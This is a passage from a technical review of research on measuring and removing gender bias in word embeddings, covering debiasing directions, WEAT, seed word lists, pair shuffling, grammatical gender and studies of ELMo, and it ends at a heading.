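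Gonen and Goldberg repeated these three tests on the hard-debiased embedding, using people's names in all of them because debiasing already handles words like *girl* and *brother* well. All three associations remained statistically significant, though the third only barely (p = 0.047). Vargas and Cotterell's results on the same Google News embedding were more mixed. After they removed the first component from every word, the effect size for career and family fell from 1.622 to 1.327 but remained significant. The effect size fell from 1.159 to 0.288 for science and arts, and from 0.998 to −0.540 for mathematics and arts, and neither result was significant.

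Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that with only one word in each set, WEAT's effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying similarities are. They could make *door* seem more male than *curtain* by using *masculine* and *feminine* as the attributes, and more female by using *woman* and *man*. Sets of eight words, as in the tests above, avoid this extreme case. But halving every association $s(w,A,B)$ would still leave both the effect size and the p-value unchanged. A significant result after debiasing therefore shows that the pattern persists, but not how strong it still is.

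In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) compared direct bias and WEAT as they removed more and more components from GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another static embedding. The first component explained about 48% of the variance of their difference vectors, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. Since ten components did not explain all the variance, Kresin and colleagues must have used more than ten pairs, so 48% is well above chance.

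In all three embeddings, removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero, and removing others made almost no difference. WEAT scores declined more slowly as more components were removed, and sometimes rose again. Removing any single component had little effect on WEAT. Each additional removal moved the word vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours.

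Kresin and colleagues take the drop in direct bias as strong evidence that this kind of bias lies mainly in one direction. But direct bias is a projection on a gender direction, and their definition doesn't specify how they obtained that direction. If they used the first component, they measured bias along the same direction they removed, which gives zero for any set of words and any direction, even a meaningless one. If they used a similar direction, such as *he* minus *she*, the drop shows only that the two directions nearly coincide. The WEAT result is more informative because WEAT does not use the direction they removed.

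### What hard debiasing promised

Defenders of the method can reply that it completely removes a precisely defined quantity. Gonen and Goldberg themselves accept that it perfectly removes the gender direction from neutral words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues made this defence mathematical by proving that, under certain conditions, subtracting projections gives the same vectors as training on text in which the two words of each defining pair are interchangeable in their associations with other words. One condition is that the embedding reproduces the statistics of its training text exactly, which real embeddings don't. Another is that the subspace must include the difference vectors of all the pairs. Ten difference vectors that are not parallel can span up to ten dimensions, so removing only the first component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also requires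 vectors with their original lengths, whereas the 2016 study rescaled them.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the chosen pairs. A word that is neutral between *man* and *woman* may still be closer to *policewoman* than to *policeman*, because the difference vectors of the two pairs may not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters.

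The reply answers the charge that hard debiasing fails by its own definition, but it does not fully answer Gonen and Goldberg. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted both to make neutral words equally distant from *he* and *she* and to reduce gender associations among the neutral words themselves. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for the second aim and offered the softball example as a promising sign. After debiasing, *receptionist* and *waitress* moved down the list of occupations closest to *softball*. But neither this example nor the guarantee about pairs can support their claim that the resulting embeddings "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias".

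Removing the direction can still help in an application. Wang and colleagues trained a program to work out which person a pronoun refers to, then compared its accuracy on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the gap was 29.0 percentage points on one type of sentence and 15.2 on another. Hard debiasing reduced these gaps to 19.7 and 2.3. Removing a component they associated with word frequency before hard debiasing reduced them to 7.7 and 0.9. They chose that component because removing it did the most to break up Gonen and Goldberg's clusters, so in this case less leftover clustering went along with less stereotyped behaviour.

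## Changing and shuffling the word pairs

A concept direction depends on the words chosen to define it, and researchers often reuse words from earlier work. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists of such seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences, and two relied on crowd workers (some papers did more than one).

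Some lists include the association they are supposed to measure. One list for domestic work contains *mom*, *mum* and *nanny*, so it would link women with housework in almost any text. Other lists barely differ from each other. Garg and colleagues' lists of common Black and white American surnames share 19 of their 20 names, so subtracting one list's average vector from the other's cancels everything except *Howard* and *Nelson*. To measure how well a direction separates two lists, Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along it and compared the lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The surnames scored 0.050, compared with 0.909 for a pair of lists with words such as *sister* and *brother*.

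Even reasonable lists for the same concept can lead to different conclusions. Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and, separately, on reviews of history and biography. They took six lists of female words from published papers and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews. Someone comparing how negatively the two genres' reviewers portray women would find a clear difference with some lists and none with others. One of the six lists contains stereotypically female occupations, such as *receptionist*, instead of words for women, so some of this variation is unsurprising.

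### One pair at a time

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested the ten pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues separately, on the same Google News embedding. They scored 320 professions with each pair and measured how well the pairs agreed on which professions lean female, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 when they subtracted a profession's cosine with the male word from its cosine with the female word, and 0.42 when they used the projection on the pair's difference vector. With either formula, only about a quarter of the professions had the same sign under all ten pairs. By projection, *surgeon* leans male with *she* and *he*, but female with *woman* and *man*. Changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation about two-thirds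 of the time.

The difference vectors are quite similar, with an average cosine of 0.5, compared with 0.00 for differences between randomly chosen words. By the formula for unit differences given earlier, the first principal component of the ten pairs therefore explains at least 55% of the variance. But two difference vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so they would give a randomly directed word vector opposite signs a third of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. Agreement on the professions is only somewhat higher. The first component can therefore explain much of the variance even when different pairs often give the same word opposite signs.

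Random variation in training is probably not the main cause. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained each of their embeddings 32 times with different random seeds and scored words with 23 gender pairs. Most words and most pairs had a test-retest reliability above 0.6, so a pair's scores tend to be similar across training runs.

Zhang and colleagues also tried words whose gender is known. They used 26 animal names, such as *hen* and *rooster*, and 58 words for character traits based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable in women or in men. With cosines, agreement with the correct answer averaged a kappa of 0.42 for animals and 0.17 for traits. No pair was best at both. *Woman* and *man* scored 0.54 on animals but 0.07 on traits, while *mother* and *father* scored 0.23 on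 animals and 0.45 on traits. Perhaps words like *compassionate* and *gentle* appear more often in sentences about parents.

These results are a good reason not to rely on one word pair. They are weaker evidence about a direction pooled from all ten pairs, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

### Shuffling the pairs

PCA on difference vectors depends on how the words are paired as well as on which words are in the two lists. Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the pairing matters. They trained 100-dimensional word2vec vectors on two and a half months of *New York Times* articles, repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of the text, and applied PCA with within-pair centring.

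With the original ten gender pairs, one component dominated. The words with the highest cosines at one end were *herself*, *ms*, *her*, *she* and *pregnant*, and at the other end *himself*, *his*, *syndergaard* (a baseball pitcher), *baseball* and *pitching*. When the words were shuffled, so that *herself* was paired with *man* and *daughter* with *he*, for example, no single component dominated, although the components' shares of the variance still fell more steeply than for random words. In another shuffle of the same words, *son*, *father*, *mother* and *aunt* all appeared at the same end of the first component.

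It may seem odd that gender could drop out of the first component, since every pair still contains a female word and a male word. In fact, shuffling doesn't change the mean difference at all. It is the average of the female words minus the average of the male words, $m=\bar a-\bar b$, whichever way we pair them (provided that we don't rescale the differences). What changes is $S$, the covariance of the differences around their mean:

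$$S=A+B-K-K^\top,\qquad K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)^\top$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the covariance matrices of the female words and the male words, and $K$ measures how much the two words in a pair vary together. In the original list, *mother* and *father* are both family words and *she* and *he* are both pronouns, so $K$ cancels much of $A$ and $B$. $K$ averages zero over all possible shuffles, which leaves $A+B$, the full variation among the female words plus that among the male words. Within-pair centring still adds $mm^\top$, but the contrast between family words and other words may now be larger.

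For some other concepts, shuffling increased the variance explained by the first component. Antoniak and Mimno found this with eight pairs for social class, such as *richest* and *poorest*. They report similar results for some lists with no natural pairing, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Shuffling lists of surnames made no significant difference.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the work with newly written code and mostly confirmed these findings. The first component usually explained much more variance with ordered pairs than with shuffled ones, but again it sometimes explained more with shuffled pairs. The first component of the shuffled pairs still ranked gender words highly, but it did not separate female from male: *mother* and *boyfriend* appeared at the same end, and *she* and *his* ranked next to each other. The second component of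 the shuffled pairs also had gender words such as *her* at its ends, while the second component of the ordered pairs had none.

An invented example shows how shuffled pairs can have the higher share. Suppose gender contributes 4 to the average squared length of the differences, and quirks of individual words contribute another 4, spread thinly over many directions. The first component is then gender, which explains about half of the variance. Shuffling keeps both contributions but might add 16 along the line between pronouns and family words. That line becomes the first component and explains 16/24, or 67%, of the variance, although it has nothing to do with gender.

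Something like this probably happened with the class pairs. The original list pairs *expensive* with *inexpensive* and *luxury* with *cheap*, so words about prices are paired with each other. The shuffled list pairs *luxury* with *poorest*, *expensive* with *poor*, *richest* with *inexpensive* and *affluent* with *cheap*, so half of its eight pairs mix a word about prices with a word about people. Two of these differences run from people to prices and two run the other way, but the sign of a difference doesn't affect PCA, so all four can contribute to the same component.

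Explained variance is therefore a poor guide for choosing between lists or pairings. A researcher who kept the version whose first component explained the most variance could end up with the direction furthest from the intended concept. If shuffling increases the variance explained, the ordered pairs haven't necessarily failed, because their first component may still be the one that represents class. The researcher has to check how that component ranks other words.

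For each of these comparisons of explained variance, *Bad Seeds* lists only one shuffle, and the error bars reflect resampled text, not different shuffles. The gender shuffle keeps two true pairs, *mother* with *father* and *female* with *male*, and the class shuffle also keeps two. A different shuffle could have given a larger or smaller gap.

### Are real pairs more parallel than shuffled ones?

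Word analogies can succeed even when difference vectors aren't parallel, though researchers long took them as evidence that the vectors are. They reasoned that if *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, then *woman* minus *man* must be similar to *queen* minus *king*. But Zhang and colleagues found that the best answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" is *apples*. The vectors for *man* and *woman* are so similar (their cosine is 0.77) that subtracting one from *apple* and adding the other hardly changes the vector, so the answer is likely to be the word nearest to *apple*.

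*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) compared the differences directly. It used a standard collection of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, covering grammar, word formation, facts such as countries and their capitals, and dictionary relations such as synonyms. For each relation, the researchers computed the average cosine between the difference vectors. They then shuffled the second words 50 times, leaving out true pairs, and calculated how often a cosine between two real differences was higher than one between two shuffled differences. This pairing consistency score is 0.5 if the pairing has no effect and 1 if the real differences are always more parallel than the shuffled ones.

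| Type of relation | Average cosine, real pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Average cosine, mismatched categories | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular and plural) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Facts (country and capital) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

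In word2vec, the vector differences of real pairs are more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, clearly so for grammar but only slightly for facts. The mismatched categories combine the first words of one relation with the second words of another. Their differences shouldn't represent any particular relation, yet for facts and dictionary relations they are more parallel than those of real pairs. When Fournier and colleagues drew both words at random from the vocabulary, the average cosine between differences was zero.

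Shuffled pairs can still share a direction because similar words occupy the same region of the space. If countries lie in one region and capitals in another, every vector from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from *France* to *Beijing*. This shared direction is that of the mean difference, which shuffling does not change.

Random vectors are therefore also too easy a baseline for explained variance. The largest component of 50 random vectors in 300 dimensions explains about 4% of the variance. But if shuffled factual pairs have an average cosine of 0.170, their first component explains at least 19% on average, compared with at least 21% for the real pairs. Nearly all of the apparent success comes from the difference between the two groups of words.

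Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to get from *France* to *Paris* needs the pairing to be consistent. A gender direction only has to separate female words from male ones, so two distinct groups may be enough. But the groups may also differ in some other way, and shuffling won't reveal this because every shuffled pair still takes one word from each group.

### Grammatical gender in Spanish

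Spanish grammar has a confound of this kind. Every noun is masculine or feminine, even nouns for things, such as *luna* (moon, feminine) and *sol* (sun, masculine). Articles and adjectives change form to match the noun. *Mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man) therefore differ in grammatical gender as well as in meaning. The other defining pairs also differ in both ways, so adding more pairs does not help separate the two.

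Grammatical gender has a strong effect on word embeddings. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that nouns for inanimate things lie closer to nouns of the same grammatical gender, and that debiasing methods fail to remove the effect. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found an average WEAT effect size of 1.9 for grammatical gender in Spanish, close to the maximum of 2. The usual association of men with careers and women with family had an effect size of 1.0, which was not statistically significant, and the association practically vanished when the comparison used only masculine nouns.

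Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tried to separate grammatical gender from what they call semantic gender in static Spanish and French vectors. For semantic gender, they ran PCA on the differences between defining pairs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done, and kept the first component, $d_{\text{PCA}}$. For grammatical gender, they needed words with a grammatical gender but no social one, so they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, most without a counterpart in the other gender. They then used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within them. This direction, $d_g$, predicted the grammatical gender of unseen nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

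The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they overlap but are far from identical. Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the overlap:

$$d_s=d_{\text{PCA}}-(d_{\text{PCA}}\cdot d_g)\,d_g$$

This removes about 15% of the squared length of $d_{\text{PCA}}$. In a plot of randomly selected Spanish words, most inanimate nouns had scores near zero on $d_s$, while male and female forms of occupations lay on opposite sides of zero, with the female forms further away. Zhou and colleagues treat this asymmetry as the bias, because the male and female forms of *nurse* should have different scores, but there is no grammatical reason for one to be more extreme.

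The subtraction assumes that $d_{\text{PCA}}$ and $d_g$ share only grammatical gender. If grammatically feminine nouns for things also tend to have feminine associations, $d_g$ contains some social gender, and the subtraction removes that too.

### The same problem in contextual embeddings

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) applied the idea to language models. They collected 5,988 inanimate Spanish nouns and a similar number in French, half masculine and half feminine. They placed each noun in ten neutral template sentences that mention or describe it in much the same way, and also used natural sentences from Wikipedia. They took the vectors from the last layer of BETO (a Spanish version of BERT), CamemBERT (a French model) and two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R.

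They compared LDA with two other ways of finding the grammatical direction. The centroid method subtracts the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns, or the reverse, so it is the mean difference without pairs. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that separates the groups with the widest margin and takes the direction perpendicular to it.

After removing each direction, Xiao and Li measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns had disappeared, using nouns that they had not used to find the direction. They also measured how much of the gap between male and female forms remained for 100 pairs of occupations, such as *actor* and *actriz*. Their formulas measure both gaps along a separate direction for social gender. (Another passage names the removed direction instead, but any gap along that would be exactly zero.) These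 are the averages over both languages and all the models:

| Method | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Linear SVM | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the centroid method is the most reliable, but the test gives it an advantage. The noun score measures a gap between two group averages, and the centroid direction is the gap between two group averages, so removing it should close nearly all of the gap in new nouns too. LDA finds the direction that best separates the groups. Because it divides by the spread within each group, this direction can point well away from the line between the averages, and removing it then leaves much of the gap. This casts some doubt on the earlier separation by Zhou and colleagues, who removed an LDA direction. LDA's high score on occupations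 may also mean only that it removed less overall. *Actor* and *actriz* differ in grammar as well as meaning, so a perfect method would remove part of the gap between them.

Xiao and Li overstate the evidence for their conclusion that template sentences give the best grammatical directions. Templates did remove slightly more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model, by at most 0.016. On the harmonic mean, their main measure, templates beat natural sentences for BETO in Spanish (0.949 against 0.939), but natural sentences did better for mBERT (0.884 against 0.870) and XLM-R (0.901 against 0.888).

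### Checking a direction

A shuffled control is most useful when it uses many shuffles and leaves in no true pairs, as Fournier and colleagues ran it. It should compare the words at the ends of the component as well as the explained variance. It cannot test the mean difference, which is the same for every shuffle. To test that, one can divide the words into two groups at random, much as WEAT does for its p-value, and check whether the real groups are further apart than the random ones.

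Held-out pairs guard against a different problem, which is that any direction fits the pairs that produced it. Ten unrelated differences of length 1 have an average cosine of about 0.32 with their own mean, but a new unrelated difference has an expected cosine of zero with it. If the ten differences instead have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, as the gender pairs in word2vec do, their average cosine with the mean is about 0.74, and that of a pair left out of the mean is about 0.67. But held-out pairs can share a confound with the others, as any new Spanish pair would. Detecting that requires words for which the confound varies and the concept doesn't, such as the inanimate nouns.

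Trying alternative lists can reveal problems that are hard to foresee. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, ran PCA on contextual vectors for many occurrences of *man* and *woman*, from BERT and an earlier model, ELMo. The first component separated the two words well. When they added *boy* and *girl*, it separated adults from children instead. They had not centred the pairs by subtracting their midpoints, a step that would have removed most of that age difference. Some pairs are unsuitable even with centring. In ELMo, the first two components for *Mary* and *John* separated *man* from *woman*, but those for *male* and *female* did not. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that people seldom call anyone *a male* or *a female*, and mostly use the words for animals or for exceptions to a stereotype, as in *male model*.

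## Two 2019 studies of gender in ELMo

A word's contextual vector changes from sentence to sentence, so *she* and *he* have no single difference vector. Subtracting vectors taken from unrelated sentences would work badly, because the vectors for *she* in a report of a trial and *he* in a report of a football match differ in much besides gender. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured this variation in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. On average, the first principal component of a word's vectors across contexts explained less than 5% of their variance, so a single fixed vector would be a poor substitute for them.

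Sentence swapping removes much of this variation. The researcher takes a real sentence, replaces its gendered words with their counterparts, and runs both versions through the model. Because the rest of the sentence is the same, much of its influence cancels in the subtraction. The researcher must still choose which word's vector to subtract. In *the nurse said she was tired*, it could be the swapped word or the occupation:

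$$d_{\text{swapped}}=h(\textit{she})-h(\textit{he}),\qquad d_{\text{occupation}}=h(\textit{nurse}\mid\textit{she})-h(\textit{nurse}\mid\textit{he})$$

Two 2019 studies swapped the gendered words in sentences and compared the vectors $h$ that ELMo computed for words in the original and swapped versions. One study subtracted the vectors for occupation words, and the other subtracted the vectors for the swapped words themselves. They found different numbers of principal components for gender.

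### How ELMo works

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, an early model for producing contextual embeddings. ELMo improved on the best published results in six language tasks, but BERT and its successors soon replaced it.

ELMo computes three vectors for each word. The first depends only on the word's spelling, so it is the same in every sentence, like a static embedding. The other two come from layers that add context. Each layer contains two LSTMs, which are neural networks that process a sentence one word at a time and carry information along. One runs from left to right and is trained to predict the next word, and the other runs from right to left and is trained to predict the previous one. ELMo joins their outputs end to end, so half of the 1,024 numbers in each layer's vector depend only on the word and what comes before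 it, and the other half depend only on the word and what comes after it.

Peters and colleagues found that the lower of the two context layers was better for identifying parts of speech and the upper one for distinguishing word senses. Programs that use ELMo usually take a weighted sum of all three layers.

### One component or two

In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) sampled 400 sentences from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts, each containing at least one gendered word. They made a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other, and ran PCA on the differences. Two components explained much more of the variance than the rest, compared with one in GloVe.

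Zhao and colleagues interpreted the components by projecting occupation words from a few other sentences onto them. For example, they projected *secretary* from "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" and from the same sentence with *he*. The first component separated female from male contexts, and the second separated words such as *lawyer* and *developer* from words such as *cashier* and *nurse*. They concluded that the first seems to represent gender from the context and the second the gender associated with the occupation.

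Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, sampled news sentences containing a word from Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs. They swapped that word for its counterpart and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. One principal component explained most of the variance in these differences, although it was less dominant than in word2vec. For random words, the share of variance explained declined gradually from one component to the next.

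Basta and colleagues suggest that the first component's weaker dominance may indicate less bias. But explained variance measures how closely the differences follow a single direction, not how large they are, so doubling every difference would leave it unchanged. Context also makes the difference between *she* and *he* vary from sentence to sentence, which lowers the first component's share of the variance even if the average difference stays the same.

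Neither group specifies how it centred the differences or whether it always subtracted the genders in the same order, so subtracting the mean may have removed the shift that the differences shared. Subtracting the swapped sentence's embedding from the original's would have been safer, because the sign of each difference would then depend on the gender in the original sentence.

### Why the choice of word matters

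ELMo's structure could explain the two components, though Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this. In *the engineer went back to her home*, the pronoun comes after the occupation, so changing *her* to *his* can change only the right-to-left half of the vector for *engineer*. In *she is an engineer*, the pronoun comes first, and changing it affects only the left-to-right half. The difference vectors from these two sentences are perpendicular because they have no nonzero entries in the same positions.

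Suppose that gender caused the same shift in every sentence with the pronoun first, and another shift of equal length in every sentence with the pronoun last. If 60% of the sentences had the pronoun first, PCA without mean subtraction would find two components, with 60% and 40% of the variance. Both would come from the pronoun's gender and differ only in the pronoun's position. Real sentences vary more, and some have gendered words on both sides of the occupation, but a mixture of word orders could easily produce a second component.

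Subtracting the vectors of the swapped words avoids this split. Both LSTMs process *she* or *he* itself, so both halves of the vector change in every sentence, and PCA can combine the two changes into one direction. The spelling-based layer also adds the same difference every time a given pair is swapped, but it adds nothing for an occupation word such as *engineer*, which is spelled the same in both versions.

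The cancellation also makes it harder to interpret the second component as occupational gender. The subtraction removes any part of the vector for *nurse* that does not depend on the pronoun, including any fixed association with women. PCA could still find an occupational gender direction indirectly, if stereotyped occupations responded differently to *she* and *he*. The main evidence that it did is a plot of a few chosen sentences, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the component separates occupations in general.

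The choice of word may not be the whole explanation. In a doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing*, Basta (2022) repeated the swapped-word experiment on four collections of text. One component dominated in talks, news and medical texts, but two stood out in proceedings of the European Parliament.

### Predicting gender from an occupation word

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the vector of an occupation word reveals the gender of the person it refers to. They trained a non-linear support vector machine on 539 examples from OntoNotes and tested it on 62 more, adding a gender-swapped copy of each. It predicted the gender correctly in 95.1% of the male contexts and 80.6% of the female ones.

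The occupation word's vector clearly contains gender information from the pronoun. This isn't a bias in itself, since representing the engineer in *the engineer went back to her home* as a woman is a correct reading of the sentence. The test also doesn't show that the two principal components capture gender, because the classifier used the whole vector.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap between the two accuracies as evidence that ELMo represents male gender more accurately. The figures correspond to about 59 and 50 correct answers out of 62, a gap of nine sentences. The classifier also answered "male" about 71 times out of 124. A tendency to choose "male" in doubtful cases would raise accuracy for men and lower it for women, even if the vectors encoded both genders equally well.

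ELMo's training text could contribute to such a default. Zhao and colleagues counted 5.3 million male and 1.6 million female pronouns in it. Even stereotypically female occupations appeared with male pronouns more than twice as often as with female ones (81,000 times versus 36,000).

They then measured the effect on a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In sentences where only the meaning identifies the person, the program with ELMo scored 29.6 points higher when the answer fitted an occupational stereotype than when it contradicted one. With GloVe alone, the gap was 26.6 points. The difference between the two gaps is only 3 points, although the study's introduction describes the ELMo gap as nearly 30% higher. In sentences where grammar also helps, ELMo reduced the gap from 13.5 points to 7.1.

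Sentence swapping can also reduce gender bias. Zhao and colleagues averaged the ELMo vectors of each test sentence with those of its swapped version, which reduced the gap from 29.6 points to 14.3 in one variant and 11.1 in another. Retraining the program on swapped sentences reduced the gap to 1.0.

### Is ELMo less biased than word2vec?

Basta and colleagues tested ELMo with several methods from the work on static embeddings. They measured direct bias, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction, on occupation words in sentences that contained none of the defining words. For the other tests, they chose a random sentence for each word, repeated the experiment ten times, and averaged the results. The table compares these averages with the word2vec figures from Bolukbasi and colleagues and from Gonen and Goldberg.

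| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias of occupations | 0.08 | 0 by construction | 0.03 |
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 85.56% |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.89 |

Basta and colleagues misquote two of Gonen and Goldberg's results, though neither error changes where ELMo ranks. They swap the classifier's accuracy before debiasing (98.25%) with its accuracy afterwards (88.88%), which would mean that debiasing made gender easier to predict. They also give the neighbour correlation before debiasing as 0.774 instead of 0.747, probably by transposing two digits.

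On the first three tests, ELMo appears less biased than word2vec, and on the last it appears more biased. One reason is that contextual vectors contain much more information about grammar and the rest of the sentence. In an invented example, a word vector has a gender component of 0.3 and a perpendicular remainder of length 1, so its cosine with the gender direction is 0.29. If information about the sentence adds a component of length 2, perpendicular to both, the cosine falls to 0.13. The gender component is still 0.3, and a classifier can learn to use it.

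Clustering is even more sensitive to this extra information. K-means tends to split the words along whatever varies most, which may be grammar or topic. The classifier learns from gender labels, so it can ignore such variation, which may be why its accuracy fell much less.

The comparison with word2vec also puts ELMo at a disadvantage in both tests. Basta and colleagues used Gonen and Goldberg's lists, which label a word as male or female by its projection in word2vec. The tests therefore measure how well word2vec vectors reproduce labels derived from those same vectors, while ELMo is tested on labels from a different embedding trained on other text.

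The drop in direct bias from 0.08 to 0.03 partly reflects the number of dimensions. Random directions would give a direct bias of only 0.025 in the 1,024 dimensions of one ELMo layer, and 0.046 in word2vec. On this rough comparison, both results are above chance, but ELMo's is closer to it. The number of dimensions isn't the only influence, though, because direct bias hardly changed when Basta joined all three layers end to end in the later experiments.

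The neighbour test has a more basic problem, which can be seen in Basta's thesis. Basta found each profession's 100 nearest neighbours among the other professions in the list, and correlated the share of stereotypically female or male ones with the profession's own bias. But only 68 of the professions occurred in the medical texts, so every profession had all the others as neighbours, wherever the vectors lay. The reported correlation of 1 is therefore no evidence about ELMo. The correlation was 0.97 in the news texts, where 114 professions occurred, and only 0.16 in the talks, where 144 occurred.

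The 2019 study used the same kind of test but did not report the number of neighbours, so its correlation of 0.89 may have the same flaw. Gonen and Goldberg, by contrast, used a vocabulary of about 26,000 words. The classifier is better evidence that ELMo associates ordinary words with gender. Its accuracy was also steadier in the thesis, ranging from 83% to 87% for the upper layer on all four collections.

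### Removing a direction before the context layers

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, tested whether removing a gender direction changes a program's inferences about sentences. The program labels a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, *the accountant ate a bagel* neither implies nor contradicts *the man ate a bagel*. They used templates to generate over two million pairs like this one, all of which should be labeled neutral.

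Dev and colleagues removed the gender direction in two experiments. In one, they averaged each word's ELMo vectors over a million sentences, found a gender direction in each layer, and removed it from the finished vectors. In the other, they removed the *he* minus *she* direction only from the spelling-based layer, before the LSTMs computed the other two layers. (They call this layer 1, but Peters and colleagues call it layer 0.) They retrained the inference program on the altered vectors and compared the results with those from removing random directions.

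| Direction removed | Average probability of "neutral" | Pairs labelled neutral | Pairs with probability above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 39.1% | 6.3% |
| Gender, from all finished layers | 0.423 | 41.9% | 7.9% |
| Random, from all finished layers | 0.428 | 41.2% | 11.5% |
| *He* minus *she*, from the spelling-based layer | 0.488 | 50.2% | 36.4% |
| Random, from the spelling-based layer | 0.414 | 40.2% | 6.2% |

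Removing gender from ELMo's layers after they were computed worked no better overall than removing a random direction. Difficulty finding the gender direction doesn't explain this, because in each layer the second singular value of the gendered words was less than half the first. A likely explanation is that the LSTMs had already used the gender information and spread its effects into other directions. Removing *he* minus *she* from the LSTMs' input prevents some of this.

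Removing the difference between *he* and *she* also gives the two words identical vectors in the spelling-based layer. ELMo computes everything else from that layer, so it can no longer distinguish the two pronouns. The inference program's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 88.37% to 88.04%, but a program that has to work out whom *she* refers to would probably lose more accuracy.

The test sentences use *man* and *woman*, *guy* and *girl*, and *gentleman* and *lady*, which remain distinct. But the test can't show whether the improvement comes from a weaker stereotype in *accountant* or from less gender information in *man*. *He* minus *she* is also an imperfect summary of gender in this layer. Its cosine with the first principal component of a longer list of gendered words was 0.60, an angle of 53 degrees.

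The method did not work for nationality. Dev and colleagues took the first principal component of the embeddings of eight words such as *French* and *Korean*, and tested whether the program linked nationalities with words such as *evil*. Removing that component from the spelling-based layer lowered the average probability of "neutral" from 0.698 to 0.624.

### Using many occurrences of each word

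PCA works without swapped sentences if each word occurs many times. Each occurrence has its own vector, so even two words provide enough vectors for several components. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (Karve, Ungar and Sedoc, 2019) uses ELMo vectors from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts, for lists of pronouns, names and other gendered words, without subtracting within pairs.

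They compared removing the first principal component with a softer method based on conceptors, which are matrices that shrink every component to some degree. If $\sigma_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the method multiplies that component by

$$\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\sigma_i+\alpha^{-2}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha=1$, a component with variance 9 shrinks to 10% of its length, while one with variance 0.1 keeps 91%.

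The WEAT effect size for career and family words with male and female names was 1.79 before any removal. Removing the first component did not change it for any word list. That component was computed without within-pair subtraction, so it probably represented something other than gender, such as the contrast between names and other words.

The conceptor method changed the effect size a great deal, but the result depended on the word list. The effect size was 0.70 with pronouns, 0.06 with a longer list of gendered words, and −0.61 with names. Combining separate conceptors for the lists reversed the association, giving an effect size of −0.85 with a p-value of 0.96. Karve and colleagues treat a high p-value as a sign of little bias, but their test is one-sided, so this value means that only about 4% of random regroupings would give a more negative result.

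### What later researchers made of the results

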